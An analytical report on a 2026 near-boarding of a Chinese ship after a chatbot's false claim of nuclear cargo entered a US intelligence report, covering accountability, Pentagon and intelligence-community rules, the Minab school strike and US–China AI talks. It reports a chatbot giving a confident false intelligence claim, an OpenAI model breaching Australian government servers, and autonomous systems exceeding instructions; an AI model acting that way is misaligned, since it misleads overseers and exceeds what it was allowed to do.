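The predictions in Payne's study come closest to testing this idea, because predicting a rival's next move is a factual judgement. The models did not share a tendency to exaggerate threats. Gemini expected its rivals to be more aggressive than they were, GPT-5.2 expected them to be more peaceful, and Claude was almost unbiased on average. Yet Claude reached the tactical nuclear score more often than the other two. Its aggressive choices did not come from an exaggerated view of its rivals, so a model's behaviour as a leader may be a poor guide to its reliability as an analyst.

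However, predicting an opponent's move in a game is different from identifying a cargo. A direct test would give models real or realistic documents for cargoes that researchers already know to be harmless or dangerous, and count how often each model called a harmless cargo dangerous or missed a dangerous one. The researchers could then repeat the test with the same documents, adding a sentence saying that the United States was at war with Iran. If false alarms increased without a matching improvement in detecting real weapons, the mention of war would be distorting the model's reading of the evidence.

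A second experiment could use human players, as Schneider's games do. Every team would face the same suspicious ship, but some would receive a correct report about its cargo and others a false one written by a chatbot. Researchers could record which teams asked for the original evidence, which ordered a boarding, and how those teams behaved when the search found nothing. A third group should receive the same false report from a human analyst, so that researchers could separate the effect of AI from the effect of bad intelligence.

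The analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers would be the most useful evidence about the incident itself. If they contained only a mistaken description of the cargo, the war games would have almost no bearing on the case. The games would be much more relevant if the chatbot also urged the military to stop the ship quickly, or left out less alarming explanations that its sources supported.

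## Who is accountable for a report written with AI

Companies that use AI usually hold the person who delivers work accountable for it, however much of it a chatbot did. The Maritime Executive mentioned this rule at the start of its article. Under this rule, the analyst appears to be at fault for the false report about the Chinese ship, because they asked the chatbot about the cargo, accepted the answer and sent the report.

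American judges apply a similar rule to lawyers. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca did not check that the decisions existed before he signed the filing that cited them. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the opposing lawyers could not find them. He wrote that lawyers may use AI tools but must make sure their filings are accurate.

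Schwartz trusted the chatbot and LoDuca trusted Schwartz, much as the commanders trusted the analyst's report. But unlike a court case, an intelligence report has no opposing side with a strong interest in finding mistakes. Its errors go uncorrected unless someone inside the organisation looks for them, so the organisation has to decide whose job that is.

### From the analyst to the chatbot's maker

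Each person who handles a military report delivers it to the next, so the companies' rule applies to more people than the analyst.

The analyst had the best chance to catch the error because they saw the chatbot's answer first. How careless the mistake was depends on facts that are not public, such as how much time the analyst had, what training the command gave and whether the chatbot showed its sources.

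Anyone who reviewed the report before it went out shares the responsibility, because they approved a very serious claim without tracing it to its origin. CNN's sources are not known to have mentioned a reviewer. If nobody reviewed the report, whoever allowed analysts to circulate such claims alone is at fault.

Commanders are responsible for their orders, even when they rely on other people's work. Karen Gibson, a retired lieutenant general and former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a panel in Washington that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer, Air Force Times reported. Gibson was discussing lethal strikes, but the principle also applies to an armed boarding. The commanders in the ship incident have a partial defence, because the report came in the usual format and they apparently did not know that its conclusion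 came from a chatbot.

The officials who choose an AI system can find out how often it is wrong, which an analyst usually cannot. In 2021 an Air Force general disclosed that an experimental targeting system had been right only about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, despite a confidence score of 90 per cent. In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven, the military's main AI targeting platform, identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Air Force Times cites both the 2021 and 2024 figures. They are for object recognition, so they don't indicate how accurate a chatbot is about cargo, but they show that the military can measure such errors before it gives a system to its staff.

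The chatbot maker's responsibility is the hardest to judge, because CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial or government product. A company should tell its customers honestly how often its product fails, but it has limited control over what they do with it. The Pentagon has been trying to reduce that control further. In its January strategy, it ordered officials to add "any lawful use" wording to AI service contracts within 180 days, so that suppliers could not impose narrower limits. A customer that insists on deciding alone how to use a product takes on more responsibility for the results. The deadline fell in early July, after the ship incident, so the chatbot's contract may not have contained the wording.

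### The moral crumple zone

Critics of rules like the companies' argue that blame tends to fall on the person nearest to the machine, while the organisation that chose the machine and set the pace of work escapes it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls that person a "moral crumple zone". She argues that the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators had only limited control over a complex system.

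A later accident closely fits her description. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They did not charge Uber, although federal investigators had criticised its safety procedures and its supervision of drivers.

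Some coverage of the ship incident also shifted the blame to the analyst. The summary in The Straits Times, for example, named the analyst instead of the chatbot. Other coverage blamed the AI, which also leaves out the organisation. The technology site Ars Technica, quoted by Feng, wrote of "a hallucinating AI ruining the reliability of a professional report".

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, warn against that kind of explanation. When people attribute a failure to a system's "autonomous" behaviour, they overlook the human decisions about how to train it, what to let it do and where to deploy it. Medsker and Virmani give three reasons why failures become "everyone's and no one's". No single person controls every step, the systems act faster than people can intervene, and existing rules do not fit the ways these systems fail. They were writing about AI agents, but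 the first and third reasons also fit the ship case fairly well. The second does not, because officials had time to intervene.

Earlier American mistakes show that blame can be spread too narrowly or too widely. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six other people, including managers. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the military mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

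Elish's argument is a good reason not to blame only the analyst, but it does not excuse the analyst. Accepting an allegation about nuclear components without reading the intelligence behind it would be a serious professional mistake in any organisation. If officials gave many people a tool that makes this mistake easy, without a firm rule for checking its answers, they made a different mistake with wider effects. Punishing only the analyst could also give other analysts a reason to hide their use of AI. American aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

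### The Pentagon's AI principles and its rules for weapons

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, reproduces them in full. The "responsible" principle is closest to the companies' rule. It requires personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.

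The "traceable" and "reliable" principles also put duties on the organisation. Relevant staff must understand the technology and be able to audit its data sources. Each AI system must have well-defined uses, and the department must test it for those uses throughout its life. A general-purpose chatbot fits these requirements badly because people can ask it anything. Testers might have shown that it summarised documents well without asking it to identify a ship's cargo.

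The principles are broad enough to cover the ship report, but they do not specify how much care is appropriate, who should check an answer, or what should happen to a person who fails to check it.

Directive 3000.09 is much stricter, but it would not have applied. It governs autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and some partly automated ones. Most new autonomous weapons need realistic testing, and three senior officials must approve them before development and again before use. The directive explicitly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover a chatbot that answers questions.

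This exclusion has a sensible reason, which is that a person decides whether to act on the chatbot's answer before any force is used. The military can therefore rely on that person's judgement instead of controlling the software so tightly. This works only if the person knows where the information came from and has time to question it. The commanders who received the ship report apparently did not know where its information came from until officials looked more closely.

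### The rules for intelligence analysis

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has written more detailed rules for analysts. The most important is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The standards date from 2007, and the director last approved them in June 2023, according to the official web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

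Under Directive 203, analysts must describe the sources and methods they used and how good these are. They must separate the intelligence from their assumptions and consider other plausible explanations, particularly when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They must express likelihood on a fixed scale, where "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 per cent.

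To meet these standards, the analyst reporting on the ship would have had to disclose the method, including that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion. The analyst would also have had to consider whether the cargo might be ordinary industrial equipment, and judge whether the evidence was strong enough to call the conclusion "almost certain" or only "likely".

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Directive 206, might have exposed the error even more directly. Analysts must give an endnote for each source on which a judgement depends, and should cite the most original source with the information in usable form. For the ship, that would have been the intercepted message or shipping record rather than the chatbot's account of it. The analyst would have found nothing to cite if the chatbot had invented the nuclear connection, and if it had misread a real message,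 a reader could have found the mistake by reading the original.

These directives have gaps, however, and may not cover the ship report. Both apply to members of the US intelligence community, which includes the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed services. The law that defines the community does not list Special Operations Command, but an analyst who works there might be employed by one of the members. CNN did not give enough detail to tell whether that was the case here.

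Directive 206 also covers only types of product that agencies have placed on a central list. Its definition of a disseminated product refers to work that an agency has "reviewed or validated" and sent outside its organisation. Taken literally, this definition would exempt a report that nobody reviewed from the sourcing rules, although such a report needs them most.

Another gap is that analysts may send out a report without full sourcing in a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, as long as they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. The exception is reasonable because commanders sometimes need information before anyone can write the endnotes. But the planned interception was such an operation, and US forces could have boarded the ship weeks before the sources were due.

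Neither directive clearly requires a second person to check a report's facts before it circulates. Directive 203 relies mostly on annual training and on evaluating some reports after they circulate, which may improve later work but cannot stop a particular false report from circulating.

ODNI has since added a more detailed standard for citing publicly available information, described in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. According to a personal blog post, *ICS 206–01*, the standard includes a format for citing AI-generated reports. Such a citation would alert readers that AI was involved, but would not require anyone to check the answer.

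### Hegseth's strategy and the missing standard

By contrast, the AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, put speed first. In the memo, signed on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of AI that does not do quite what people want (Department of War, 2026).

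Based on that judgement, the memo says the newest AI models should reach users within 30 days of their public release. Officials must measure how quickly each project puts AI into use, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. The memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate. It also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not fixed by law, apparently including the Pentagon's own AI principles. Nobody has shown that the board waived anything for the chatbot in the ship incident.

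Hegseth similarly said in a speech that the department now treated barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The memo contains no comparable warning about acting on a false answer and no rule for checking what an AI system produces, though its classified annexes may. Hegseth promises a "single accountable leader" for each of seven major projects, who must report progress monthly. The memo therefore makes specific people accountable for delivering AI quickly but does not make anyone accountable for the accuracy of its answers.

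The memo calls for "objectively truthful" models and orders tests of their objectivity within 90 days. But its stated concern is ideological bias, and a model without that bias could still mistake pumps for centrifuge parts. Adopting new models quickly may have some safety benefits, because an analyst with an outdated chatbot would probably get more wrong answers.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticised the memo for not mentioning ethical AI use. It also noted that Hegseth had not explicitly withdrawn the earlier preference for human control over force, which could lead commanders to interpret their duties differently. Schuler wrote in September that the Pentagon had maintained its principles on responsible AI. Both accounts can be true, because omitting a principle from a strategy does not repeal it. But the strategy gives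 officers detailed guidance on moving quickly and almost none on how much checking to do.

| Rule | Would it cover the ship report? | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | Yes, in general terms | Appropriate care by staff, and testing for defined uses |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | No, because the chatbot was not a weapon | Nothing |
| Directive 203 on analysis | Yes, if the analyst worked for a member of the intelligence community | Disclosure of sources and methods, a stated likelihood, and other explanations |
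| Directive 206 on sourcing | Only if this type of report was on the list | Endnotes to the original evidence, possibly up to 30 days late |
| AI strategy (January 2026) | Yes, as encouragement to use AI | No check on the chatbot's answer |

These rules describe what a good analysis should contain but let each organisation decide how to test a chatbot's answers, which is consistent with CNN's finding that no single standard exists for verifying AI output. One command might require a second reader while another trusts the analyst, and an officer who receives reports from both may not know which ones a second person has read.

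A minimum standard for claims that could lead to the use of force would be enough to cover the ship incident. A single standard for every use of AI would be excessive, because a mistake in a draft budget rarely endangers anyone. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to Lillis and Cohen, so it is unclear whether either had tightened its procedures in the months after the incident.

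### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times put the death toll at at least 168, including more than 100 children under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website.

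The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation into how the military missed the change. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site looked different and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the military's official database for developing targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The New York Times reported that the images of the site were seven years old.

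The evidence that outdated information caused the strike is fairly strong. It comes from several news organisations, including CNN, whose sources had been briefed on the military's preliminary findings. AI's role is much less clear. The Maven targeting platform, which used Anthropic's Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not show that the school was one of them. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. They had received no official explanation when Air Force Times published its article.

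Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied the outdated data. They may be right about the source of the error, but AI could still have contributed. Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one every 86 seconds, although the military had prepared many of them in advance, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Still, when a system produces targets faster than staff can review them, staff are more likely to miss old mistakes.

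The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He led Project Maven, the programme from which the targeting platform grew, and was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His view is stricter than the companies' rule because he holds the command responsible even when someone else supplied the bad information.

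Shanahan did not blame only individual commanders. He said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work. Senior leaders' decisions may have weakened the system further. According to Politico, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians by about 90 per cent and reduced Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. Although this does not prove that anyone skipped a check at Minab, the officers choosing targets did not make the cuts.

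At Minab, a correct observation sat in a system for years without reaching the people who needed it, whereas the false claim about the ship quickly reached commanders. Adding AI could have helped at Minab. Some targeting specialists suggest automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps, so that a person can investigate any discrepancy. In both cases, the military needed a reliable way to trace a claim about a place or a cargo back to current evidence.

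### Following the ship report through the chain

The first chance to prevent the error came when someone gave the analyst access to the chatbot. Officials could have tested it on cargo records whose contents they already knew, then limited its use or told analysts how often it was wrong. Whether they did so is not public. The analyst bears more of the blame if they used a product the command had not approved, especially if they entered classified material into it.

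The analyst then failed to check the chatbot's answer against the underlying intelligence. Using AI again to write the report probably removed another chance to notice the error. An analyst who writes a report by hand has to explain each claim, and a claim without evidence is awkward to explain. The chatbot could produce the text without that difficulty.

The next check should have come before the report circulated, but either nobody reviewed it or a reviewer missed the error. This is the clearest gap in the process. A rule requiring a second, named person to open the original evidence before releasing any claim about nuclear weapons would have added perhaps an hour.

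The report also went from a headquarters in Hawaii to the one responsible for the Middle East. Officers who receive a report from a distant headquarters cannot easily ask its author questions in person. They may assume that the sender has already checked it, while the sender may assume that they will check it again before acting.

The commanders could reasonably have got boarding teams ready while intelligence staff checked the claim, because a ship keeps moving and waiting for certainty could let a real weapons shipment through. They would be at fault if they had asked nobody to check it, but it is unknown whether they ordered the closer look.

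Officials caught the error when they looked more closely, which Shanahan says a command must do. They had time to check partly because a boarding takes longer to prepare than a missile launch. The military wants AI to speed up battlefield decisions, but that could also leave less time to find mistakes.

An investigation could still establish how much the analyst is to blame. Directive 206 requires agencies to keep a record of temporary sources, such as the transcript of a chat session, for at least a year. ODNI wrote this rule before modern chatbots existed, but the wording fits them well. If the directive covered the ship report, the chatbot's answer should be on file until at least spring 2027. The transcript would show whether the analyst ignored a warning that the cargo was uncertain or received a confident answer with convincing but false details.

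## Chinese analysts' response and proposals for cooperation with the United States

Chinese commentators had only CNN's article to work from, since any surviving record of the analyst's chat is in an American file that China cannot see. The two who spoke to the newspaper Global Times focused on how the United States and China could keep such a mistake from becoming a crisis. Experts in both countries had already proposed measures on military AI, and the two governments adopted a few between September and November 2026. Most of these measures deal with machines that act without orders, so they would have made little difference in the ship incident.

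### The article in Global Times

Global Times is a state-run tabloid that belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. It is known for combative articles about the United States, but Feng's article of 20 September is restrained, and both of its experts suggest remedies.

Shen Yi, who directs a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that AI's speed becomes a risk when militaries put speed before verification. He called cooperation on AI safety a practical requirement for crisis management, and said China and the United States could cooperate without sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. In his view, their priority should be mechanisms to stop technical failures from growing into security crises.

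Feng does not describe these mechanisms. Shen's conditions make cooperation easier to accept because neither military has to open its systems to the other, but they would have been a problem after a boarding. China would have had little reason to believe that a chatbot had caused the boarding unless the United States produced the chat record and the intercepted messages, which are the kind of sensitive data Shen would leave out. Many Chinese people rejected the American explanation of the 1999 embassy bombing even though it was quite detailed.

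Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that large models still hallucinate, so intelligence agencies must keep their traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. This advice is ordinary, but it addresses the false report itself, and the United States could follow it without negotiating with anyone.

Neither expert is quoted on the Chinese military's use of AI. China's armed forces are also developing platforms that include AI models, according to Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*. A Chinese analyst could make the same mistake about an American ship.

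### No known official statement

Neither China's foreign ministry nor its defence ministry is known to have commented on the incident. The foreign ministry does sometimes object publicly when American forces board ships. It did so even over a Panama-flagged tanker, the Centuries, which US troops seized in December 2025 after it had left Venezuela. The ministry's spokesperson Lin Jian called such seizures a "serious violation of international law", according to JURIST's *China condemns US seizure of Venezuela-linked tankers*.

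The silence over the 2026 case has several possible explanations. American forces never boarded the ship, so China had no completed act to condemn. Xi was also about to visit Washington, and a protest would have raised questions about the cargo. Chinese officials may not have known about the planned boarding before CNN's article appeared.

### Agreements that existed before September 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Erica Lonergan, who studies international security at Columbia University, quotes this wording in an article for War on the Rocks. Lonergan (2026) also points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that even if no government lets a machine launch nuclear weapons, AI can influence decisions about them by supplying the information leaders rely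 on.

The two militaries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. In *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, explains that Chinese officials do not want to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

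Two sets of rules from 2014 cover encounters at sea. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, approved by the United States, China and other Pacific countries, sets out how naval ships should signal to one another and advises captains not to aim weapons or targeting radar at ships they meet. A memorandum between the American and Chinese defence ministries covers safe behaviour by their ships and aircraft. Neither document is legally binding or settles when a navy may board a merchant ship. They could have helped if a Chinese warship had approached during the boarding.

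### What Trump and Xi agreed

The September summit produced an agreement to talk about AI but no specific limit on its military use. Shortly before it, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Experts from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the countries need a habit of talking. The official statements that followed the summit announced two modest steps: a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents.

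*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, shows that the two governments used slightly different wording. The White House referred to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council kept the usual term. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced both steps without mentioning military AI. China's account of the leaders' meeting said, in very broad terms, that AI "must be kept under human control".

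China's foreign ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating better during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue with the United States took place within the regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In an emergency at sea, a message to trade officials would still have to reach the commanders on both sides. By 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

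The clearest statement on military AI came after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters story, gives only his account, and China is not known to have confirmed it. The claim is plausible because Xi publicly called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

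There is no evidence that the ship incident led to any of this. The day before CNN published its story, Reuters had reported plans for government talks on AI. Some American officials had known about the incident since the spring and may have had it in mind, but none has said so.

### The proposals from Brookings and Fudan

About a week before CNN's report, the Washington think tank Brookings published proposals by Melanie Sisson, one of its senior fellows, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Their article, *Advancing human control of military AI*, gives an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses of military AI.

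Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the target country might not be able to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack.

Jiang proposed that AI should never decide independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. If an AI system did something unexpected, either government could call to explain that it was an accident, that nobody had authorised it, or that officials were still looking into the cause. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when AsiaOne carried the Reuters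 story on 17 September.

Sisson and Jiang wrote before the public knew about the ship, so most of their ideas understandably do not apply to it. The shared definition of "control" is an exception, because its wording would determine whether a promise of human control covered the case. If "control" means only that a person gives the order, the planned boarding would easily have met the standard. A stricter definition could also require the person to know where the information came from, and the commanders apparently would not have met it. Bessent's phrase, a human "being involved", is closer to the weaker definition.

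### Alpert and the Australian servers

Cory Alpert, who worked in the Biden administration, called for guard rails between the United States and China in *US v China* (2026), an opinion article published in The Straits Times on 30 September. He began with the OpenAI model's breach of Australian government servers, which became public during Xi's visit. In his view, the breach raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without any political decision behind them.

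"For the first time" is too strong, because Sisson had described almost the same danger weeks earlier. A 2022 article from the Washington think tank CNAS had also warned that weapon systems on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. But Alpert is right that such an act would be hard to handle diplomatically, because a government that truthfully denied ordering it might not be believed.

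If US forces had boarded the ship, by contrast, the United States could not have blamed a machine for acting alone. It would have had to admit that its own officers had acted on a bad report, and guard rails for autonomous systems would not have changed that.

### Testing the proposals against the ship

| Measure | Would it have prevented the false report? | Would it have stopped the operation sooner? | Would it have limited the consequences of a boarding? |
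|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons use (2024) | No | No | Only in a crisis that had become nuclear |
| Human involvement in major operations (2026, as Bessent described it) | No | No, because people were already in charge | Very little |
| Human authority over cyberattacks on nuclear command systems (Sisson) | No | No | Slightly, if the crisis had spread to computer networks |
| A strict definition of human control (based on Jiang's idea) | No | Possibly, if it required commanders to know the source | Very little |
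| Hotline for AI incidents (Jiang) | No | Unlikely | Possibly, if both sides had used it quickly |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | No | Unlikely | Probably, if Chinese officials had answered |
| Rules for encounters at sea | No | No | Yes, if warships had met |
| Checking against several sources (Tian) | Probably, if done before the report went out | Yes, if done later | No |

In principle, a hotline could have stopped the boarding. American officials could have asked China what the ship was carrying, and Chinese officials could have obtained the cargo list from the owner or the port. But officers who believed the report would have worried a call might warn smugglers. They might also have distrusted the answer, as the United States did in the Yinhe dispute of 1993. An agreed inspection in port, like the one that settled that dispute, would have been better than an unexplained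 boarding or a telephone call alone.

A hotline reserved for AI incidents is also limited because a government can use it to report an error only if it knows that AI was involved. Without the late review of the intelligence report, the United States might have gone days knowing only that its boarding party had found no nuclear parts. An ordinary military line would have been more useful, because officers could have used it before they knew what had gone wrong. The planned memorandum on crisis communication may therefore matter more than the AI channel in cases like this.

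Even a good communication line might have been too slow, because a boarding can turn violent within minutes and Freeman expects a Chinese response to take days. Shipboard defence systems add to the danger because, as CNAS pointed out, they can fire without a human decision. A pledge that covers only "major" operations may not apply to these systems.

The two governments would also have to decide what counts as an AI incident. Chatbots make minor errors constantly, and nobody would want to report them all to Beijing. A threshold based on consequences would be easier to apply, such as whether an error led one country's military to prepare to use force against the other. The ship incident would have met that threshold. But reporting it would have revealed that the United States was intercepting communications about Chinese shipping, so Washington would have had a strong reason not to disclose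 a near-miss that China had not noticed.

### Why such promises are hard to verify

Lonergan writes that the new dialogue and channel have no means of enforcement or verification. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

A Cold War example shows why this kind of measure can work. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea. The rules did not require inspectors, because each navy could see when the other's ships came too close. A rule that analysts must check a chatbot's answers would be harder to verify, because Chinese officers could not see whether analysts at an American command had followed it.

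Promises about human control are difficult to check for similar reasons. Inspectors can count missiles, but a military can add or remove a human approval step by changing its software, perhaps minutes after an inspection. Even a record that an officer approved an attack would not show whether the officer had considered it carefully or simply clicked a button. Better evidence would require access to secret systems, which Shen's approach to cooperation rules out and the Pentagon would be unlikely to grant.

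Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal for Trump and Xi to extend the nuclear understanding to other nuclear powers and ask their governments to work out how to implement and verify it. Extending it looks achievable, since France and Britain had already issued similar statements. Verification is much harder, and the two governments organise their work on AI differently. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share the work.

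Some parts of an agreement would still be easy to test. Each side could call the other at both agreed and unannounced times and record how long an answer took. The governments could also rehearse a false alarm about a merchant ship. Neither exercise would prove that commanders check their intelligence, but repeated failures to answer would be an early warning that the line would be unreliable in a crisis.

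### The publicity value for each side

CNN's article was obviously useful to Chinese media because it made the American military look reckless just before a summit. By 19 September the website Sina had published a version headlined "Did AI almost set off a China–US conflict?" (Sina's *AI差点引爆中美冲突？* (2026)). One of its hashtags said that American forces had gullibly trusted AI. Sina's version cited Global Times, which had cited CNN.

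The incident also suited China's existing positions. Its diplomats say that weapons should remain under human control and that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. An American error supports the first position without China giving anything up, and an appeal for cooperation makes China look like the more responsible country. Even so, Feng's two experts made sensible points, and the government did not use the incident for a public campaign.

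The US administration had more reason to talk about the new agreements than about the ship. Bessent listed the understanding on human involvement among the major achievements of Trump's trip. In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. Washington can present the understanding as progress without admitting an error, since humans were already making the decisions in the spring.

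Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make the September agreements more useful in a case like the near-boarding by deciding whether a false intelligence report counts as an AI incident and naming the officers who must answer calls about such incidents.
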